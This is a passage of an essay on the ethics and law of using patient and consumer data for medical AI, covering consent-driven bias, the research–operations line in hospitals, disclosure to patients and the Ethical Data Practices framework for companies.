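One alternative is to let people use a model without giving them a copy. Geneticists already do something similar with imputation servers, which compare a genome with a reference panel of other people's genomes to estimate the parts that a test did not measure. Users upload their data and receive the results, but not the panel. In its December 2025 draft, NIH raises the possibility of letting approved researchers run such servers with controlled-access data. The researchers would have to protect the panel from disclosure and known attacks and meet NIH's security standards, and a federal agency would have to fund or operate the server. A repository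 that hosted a generative model in the same way could refuse certain uses and record the rest.

NIH took comments on the draft until March 18, 2026, and then published them as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (NIH, 2026). In October NIH (2026) announced the Bio Genesis Mission, in which it will work with the Department of Energy, the research organization Biohub and others to develop predictive models of human biology using existing biomedical data. If any of that data is under controlled access, NIH will itself have to decide who may use the models and for what.

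### Whether consent biases the data

Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, objects to relying so heavily on individual consent. Medical AI compares a patient with many earlier patients, so it needs data from all kinds of people. In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, Evans (2023) warns that consent requirements can bias this data and make health care less equitable.

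Suppose a hospital has 8,000 patients from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority. If it uses everyone's records, the minority makes up 20% of the training data. If 80% of the majority consent but only 40% of the minority do, the hospital has 6,400 majority records and 800 minority records, and the minority's share falls to 11%. Those 800 patients may also differ from the rest of the minority group. If the sickest patients are the least likely to consent, the model will learn too little about severe illness in that group, and getting consent from more healthy people won't correct this.

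Some ethicists accept selection bias as a consequence of requiring consent. Evans quotes Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at NIH, who wrote that selection bias is not in itself a valid ethical reason for waiving consent. Evans thinks this position would require researchers to sacrifice the validity of their results to the principle of consent. She also considers the principle recent, since a national commission found in 1978 that studies of existing records did not normally involve consent.

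In *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25*, Evans defends an older approach to medical privacy that places duties of care on whoever handles the data, and she doesn't want hospitals to share records freely. She thinks using data without consent is not wrong in itself but becomes a problem when the protections that replace consent are weak, as she believes HIPAA's are. She adds that consent protects privacy less than people suppose, because a study of those who agree can reveal facts about similar people who refused, for example in small tribal communities. She discloses that her work had NIH funding from a project that assembles hospital data for AI.

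Evans's account of how consent could bias a dataset is convincing, but it probably explains only part of the bias in current medical AI. HIPAA already lets hospitals share de-identified records without patients' consent, and models trained on such records can still be biased. The algorithm that Saria described at the 2020 workshop favored white patients because it used past spending as a measure of need, and a larger dataset would not have fixed that. Evans herself partly blames institutions that hesitate to use the legal routes HIPAA gives them. Her objection is stronger for genomic repositories, where NIH expects people to opt in.

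Ignoring consent can also skew the data. Hammer Breslow and Smith expect participation to fall if volunteers believe others can use their DNA against their communities. The groups with the most reason to fear this may already be missing from the data.

Ossorio's position answers Evans's objection only in part. Her article supports the view that consent is not enough, since a limit on a consent form does little if researchers ignore it. Her workshop remarks also suggest that a hospital that dropped its consent forms would not remove the inequalities she blamed for biased models, and could leave more patients feeling exploited. But neither her abstract nor the workshop summary addresses whether asking for consent makes training data less representative, or how much bias she would accept to preserve patients' choice.

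Her work on compliance raises a problem for Evans's alternative. If hospitals and repositories stopped asking for consent, patients would depend even more on researchers to follow the rules, so someone would have to enforce those rules much better than NIH has so far.

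## Where research rules stop: hospital operations and private companies

Better enforcement of research rules would not help patients whose hospital says it isn't doing research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which usually means knowledge that holds beyond the hospital's own patients. HIPAA similarly treats quality improvement as health care operations as long as generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose. Both tests depend on what the hospital wants to learn, not on the risk to patients, and a hospital can often describe the same project as either research or quality improvement.

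### The line between research and operations

In July 2020, Robbins and Brodwin reported in STAT that a growing number of US hospitals were using AI to advise on patients' care without telling them. Ossorio told the reporters that no clear line separates research from quality control and hospital operations. She thought people "throw a lot of things into the operations bucket". She would apply for IRB approval if she were in the hospitals' place, and "either get consent or justify why you could waive it". STAT quotes her directly, so these remarks are firmer evidence of her views than the workshop summary, although the reporters chose the quotations.

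Two tools in the article are useful test cases, though both involve using a finished model on patients, not training one. UCLA Health had a neural network that identified primary care patients likely to enter the hospital or visit the emergency room often in the next year. Its former chief data officer called this work clinical operations and "not a research project". Oregon Health and Science University (OHSU) used an algorithm to monitor most of its adult inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its chief technology and data officer compared the tool to collecting vital signs.

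An alert from the Oregon tool was much harder for doctors to interpret than a high temperature. The algorithm had monitored 18,000 patients and flagged 1,659, and nurses indicated concern about 210 of those, roughly one in eight. These figures don't show how many of the flagged patients had sepsis or how many cases the tool missed. An OHSU spokesperson said the tool's effect on deaths and length of stay was inconclusive. UCLA had not finished assessing its own tool.

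Ossorio found it "disturbing" that hospitals were deploying tools without this kind of information, and said they should do the research before using a tool in medical decisions. She accepted that clinicians might be treating the predictions as just one more piece of data. But unless hospitals publish how they use the tools, she said, outsiders can't tell how heavily clinicians rely on them.

The legal definition of research makes this problem worse. A hospital that tests its tool carefully and wants other hospitals to learn from the results moves closer to doing research, and so to needing IRB review, while one that installs the same tool and never checks it stays well within operations. Under Ossorio's approach both would apply to the board, so a hospital could no longer avoid review by not testing its tool.

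She did not say what an IRB should decide about either tool. An IRB might well waive consent for the sepsis alerts, because some patients arrive too ill to discuss them. But it could first ask how often the algorithm is wrong and how the hospital would notice any harm it caused. UCLA's tool makes predictions about the next year, which leaves time to ask patients. They may also have more reason to want a say. If the clinic uses the predictions to decide who gets extra help, a patient whom the model wrongly ranks as low-risk misses that help without knowing it.

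In reporting the main objection, Ossorio said many people "justifiably" think hospitals should carry out quality-control activities that involve gathering data, and argue that seeking consent for each one would burden and confuse patients. Karyn Baum, a doctor leading the rollout of a discharge-planning tool at M Health Fairview in Minnesota, preferred to spend the time asking patients whether they had a ride home or stairs to climb. The reporters asked four seriously ill patients, and three said they would not have wanted to know about such a tool.

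This is a good objection to universal consent but a weaker one to IRB review, because a board can waive consent. Review would still take staff time, and a large hospital may use dozens of tools. Asking patients is at least possible on a small scale. The orthopedics department at Parkland Hospital in Dallas asked patients to agree to a tool that predicts whether a patient will die within 48 hours.

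Classifying work as operations also affects model training, which the interview doesn't cover. A hospital that builds a sepsis model for its own wards can treat the work as operations and use named records without patients' authorization. If it later licenses the model to a company, it will have used those records for a commercial purpose that no board reviewed.

### What hospitals should tell patients

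US law rarely settles whether doctors must tell patients about their use of AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that informed consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, and that there is little case law. Patients seem to want to be told. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

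Those figures come from an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu. They propose that hospitals consider how likely a tool is to cause physical harm and how useful it would be for patients to know about it. A patient who knows that AI drafted an email, for example, may be quicker to question something odd in it. Under their proposal, hospitals would seek consent if both are high, notify patients if only one is, and do neither if both are low. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* adds that the three want hospitals to be open as organizations about their use of AI, even when they needn't tell each patient, and to involve patients in governing it.

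Mello and her colleagues count only the risk that remains after human review, so their assessment of the sepsis tool depends heavily on how reliably nurses catch its mistakes. *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, criticizes this reliance on human review because clinicians often defer to a machine's judgment and many hospitals lack the staff and data to measure how often errors get through. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of health care organizations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't assess a tool will be tempted to put it in the category that requires no action.

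The commentary acknowledges that disclosure has drawbacks. Patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' messages, but rated them much lower once they knew AI was involved. Disclosure could therefore lead some patients to turn down better care. That is a reason to be selective about what to disclose, but a hospital that has never measured whether its tool improves care can't rely on it.

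Ossorio's demand for research addresses this gap more directly than any disclosure rule. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that informed consent can't replace rigorous standards for safety, effectiveness and equity. They also criticize "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a bundle of terms or go without care at the clinic. Some hospitals in the STAT investigation took an even looser view of consent, holding that patients agreed to the algorithms simply by being admitted.

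### Why notice and consent fails

Technology companies rely on a version of front-door consent whenever someone installs an app. Many of these companies fall outside both HIPAA and the Common Rule, and US privacy regulation has depended mainly on notice and consent since the 1970s. Under this approach, a company discloses its data practices and treats the user's agreement as permission. Ossorio and Mello, writing with McCoy, Allen and others in *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* (2023), reject notice and consent as a sufficient basis for privacy.

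McCoy and colleagues object in principle that agreement alone doesn't make a use of data fair or valuable, partly because one person's data can reveal facts about others who never agreed, as in the Havasupai case. They also think notice and consent shifts power to companies, which set terms that users can't negotiate.

In practice, the choice often isn't free or informed. People can't reasonably refuse data collection if they need a website to apply for a job or claim a government benefit. Reading every privacy policy a person encountered online would take about 250 hours a year, or six working weeks, according to an estimate that was more than ten years old when the paper appeared. People with money can buy tools to protect their privacy, which makes it a luxury.

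McGraw and Mandl (2021), in *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data*, make much the same case and add that companies collecting data often can't predict how it will be used. This is a particular problem for machine learning, where a developer may decide years later what model to build.

### The Ethical Data Practices framework

McCoy and colleagues propose three substantive principles for companies: minimize harm to individuals and groups, distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and respect people's considered choices about their data. The first two limit the third, so a person's consent can't justify a practice that exploits or discriminates against others.

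Because these principles can conflict, the framework adds three principles for how companies make decisions. Transparency means disclosing the purposes, recipients and foreseeable risks of data use, but not trade secrets. Accountability requires standards and penalties for breaking them. Inclusion gives affected people a real chance to shape company policy.

The substantive principles resemble those of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of research ethics behind the Common Rule. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pike had called that report "generally ill-suited" to modern data. McCoy and colleagues agree that its requirement of individual informed consent is ill-suited, but they keep its principles because these still cover the main ethical questions and have supported a lasting body of regulation. They also keep a role for consent. They want companies to rule out harmful and low-value uses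 first and then let people choose among the acceptable ones.

The framework turns the principles into five practical imperatives, which the paper applies to an imaginary app for tracking changes in mood.

| Imperative | General rule | The mood-tracking app |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize collection and retention | Collect and keep only what the service needs or what users would reasonably expect. | The developer keeps reviewing which data the app needs and avoids unnecessary links to users' other online profiles. |
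| Offer fewer but more meaningful choices | End low-value sharing outright, so that users can concentrate on important decisions. | The app shares nothing with researchers by default. Users may opt in to sharing with vetted partners and can stop later. |
| Provide meaningful disclosure | Give users a short statement, and publish a full policy for regulators and watchdogs. | Patients and users help write a short account of what the app collects and who may receive it. |
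| Assess social impact | Look regularly for practices that exploit, exclude or discriminate against disadvantaged groups. | The company works through a checklist before launch and later meets with stakeholders to correct practices that may stigmatize patients. |
| Ensure meaningful stakeholder engagement | Give affected people a continuing say in policy. | Patients and mental health professionals help design the privacy settings and review proposed data sharing. |

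The first imperative would change a lot of current practice. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of consumer genetic-testing companies in which 45% said they would keep genetic data indefinitely or until the customer asked them to delete it. Another 42% didn't say, but implied that they could keep it indefinitely. The second imperative would end the sale of personal data for behavioral advertising, which existing laws such as California's only let people opt out of. For medical research, McCoy and colleagues favor asking people to opt in where feasible, and note that 80% of customers of the genetics company 23andMe reportedly opted in.

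The mood app example covers sharing data but not training a model. Suppose the developer wants to train a model on users' logs to predict episodes of depression. If the app offers those predictions to users, the training is part of a service they asked for. If the developer plans to license the model to employers, users would hardly expect it, and a sentence in the privacy policy wouldn't make it acceptable. A model meant to improve the app for future users falls in between. McCoy and colleagues would have the company judge the value of such uses case by case, openly and with the people affected.

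The developer might also try to avoid the framework by de-identifying the logs first. The paper follows California law in defining personal data as information that identifies a person or household or could reasonably be linked with one, but it doesn't discuss whether de-identified training data meets that definition. This is a considerable gap for medical AI, since hospitals often de-identify records before sharing them.

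Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people by text message, shows how much currently depends on a data holder's goodwill. It had given academic researchers access to its data and also planned to use the data commercially through a company called Loris.ai. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* points out that the service's ethical standards were voluntary and that the law does not currently require consent for research on data held by private organizations. According to the commentary, the academics who wrote about the data-sharing program did not know of the commercial plan. Under the framework, users and outside experts would have had a chance to review that plan.

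### Criticism of the framework

McCoy and colleagues say that self-regulation is inadequate and that government will have to enforce ethical data practices. They still hope companies will voluntarily adopt the framework in the meantime to protect their reputations, attract customers who care about privacy or prevent stricter laws. In an editorial in the same journal, *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change*, Spector-Bagdady and Price (2023) doubt that these incentives work.

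They cite evidence that only one consumer in 1,000 opens a website's terms of service, and that the median time spent reading a policy is 29 seconds. About 81% of Americans say the risks of commercial data sharing outweigh the benefits, yet people readily trade their data for convenience. Giving users detailed control can even make them share more. This is a problem for the second imperative, because a company could offer better choices and collect more data as a result. It is less of a problem if the company has already ruled out the worst uses, as the framework requires.

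Spector-Bagdady and Price support government regulation but expect problems with it too. Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law when they wrote, and they cite another scholar's argument that IRBs, the best-known attempt to put the Belmont principles into practice, have largely failed. Lawsuits have not made up for these shortcomings. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient unsuccessfully sued the company and the University of Chicago Medical Center over their sharing of patient data.

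Other commentators questioned the principles themselves. *No Means No* (2023) proposes dignity as a fourth substantive principle, whereas McCoy and colleagues treat it as part of respecting autonomy. *Beyond Individual Rights* (2023) presents "data solidarity" as a way to give people meaningful control. McCoy and colleagues replied briefly in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2024), calling the commentaries "thoughtful and incisive".

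A gift from the consulting firm Deloitte to the University of Pennsylvania supported the work. Ossorio disclosed bioethics consulting for the drug companies Eli Lilly and Roche-Genentech. A consulting firm could profit from helping clients comply with a voluntary checklist, and drug companies benefit when ethicists class medical research as a valuable use of data. But the paper also calls for binding laws and strict limits on data collection, which many companies would resist, and it contains no sign that the funder or her clients shaped its conclusions.

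### Can IRB review fit with doubts about consent?

Ossorio's 2020 advice to hospitals can be reconciled with the paper she signed three years later, which describes individual informed consent as ill-suited to the use of personal data. She advised hospitals to seek independent review and either obtain consent or justify going without it, so consent was only one possible outcome. Even when people agree to take part in a study, an IRB must still find the risks reasonable. Consent can also be more meaningful in a hospital, where a patient might discuss one tool with a doctor instead of facing hundreds of privacy policies alone.

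IRBs are a poorer match for the rest of the framework. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board reviewing the training of a model could therefore ignore how the finished model might disadvantage a group, which a social impact assessment should examine. An IRB also needs only one member from outside the institution. McCoy and colleagues point instead to a proposal by Mello and Glenn Cohen of Harvard for committees to review companies' requests for hospital data, with patients holding at least half the seats.

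The Common Rule also doesn't require IRB review of a company's privately funded research. Hospitals could fill part of this gap through their contracts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that hospitals require developers to follow the framework before using patients' data, and Spector-Bagdady and Price want academic medical centers to use their valuable records to bargain for better protections. Both proposals fit Ossorio's call at the 2020 workshop for rules on arrangements between hospitals and companies.

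But hospitals have their own interests in these deals. McCoy and colleagues give the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which licensed images of patients' tissue slides to a startup without open bidding. Several of the center's leaders had a financial stake in the startup.
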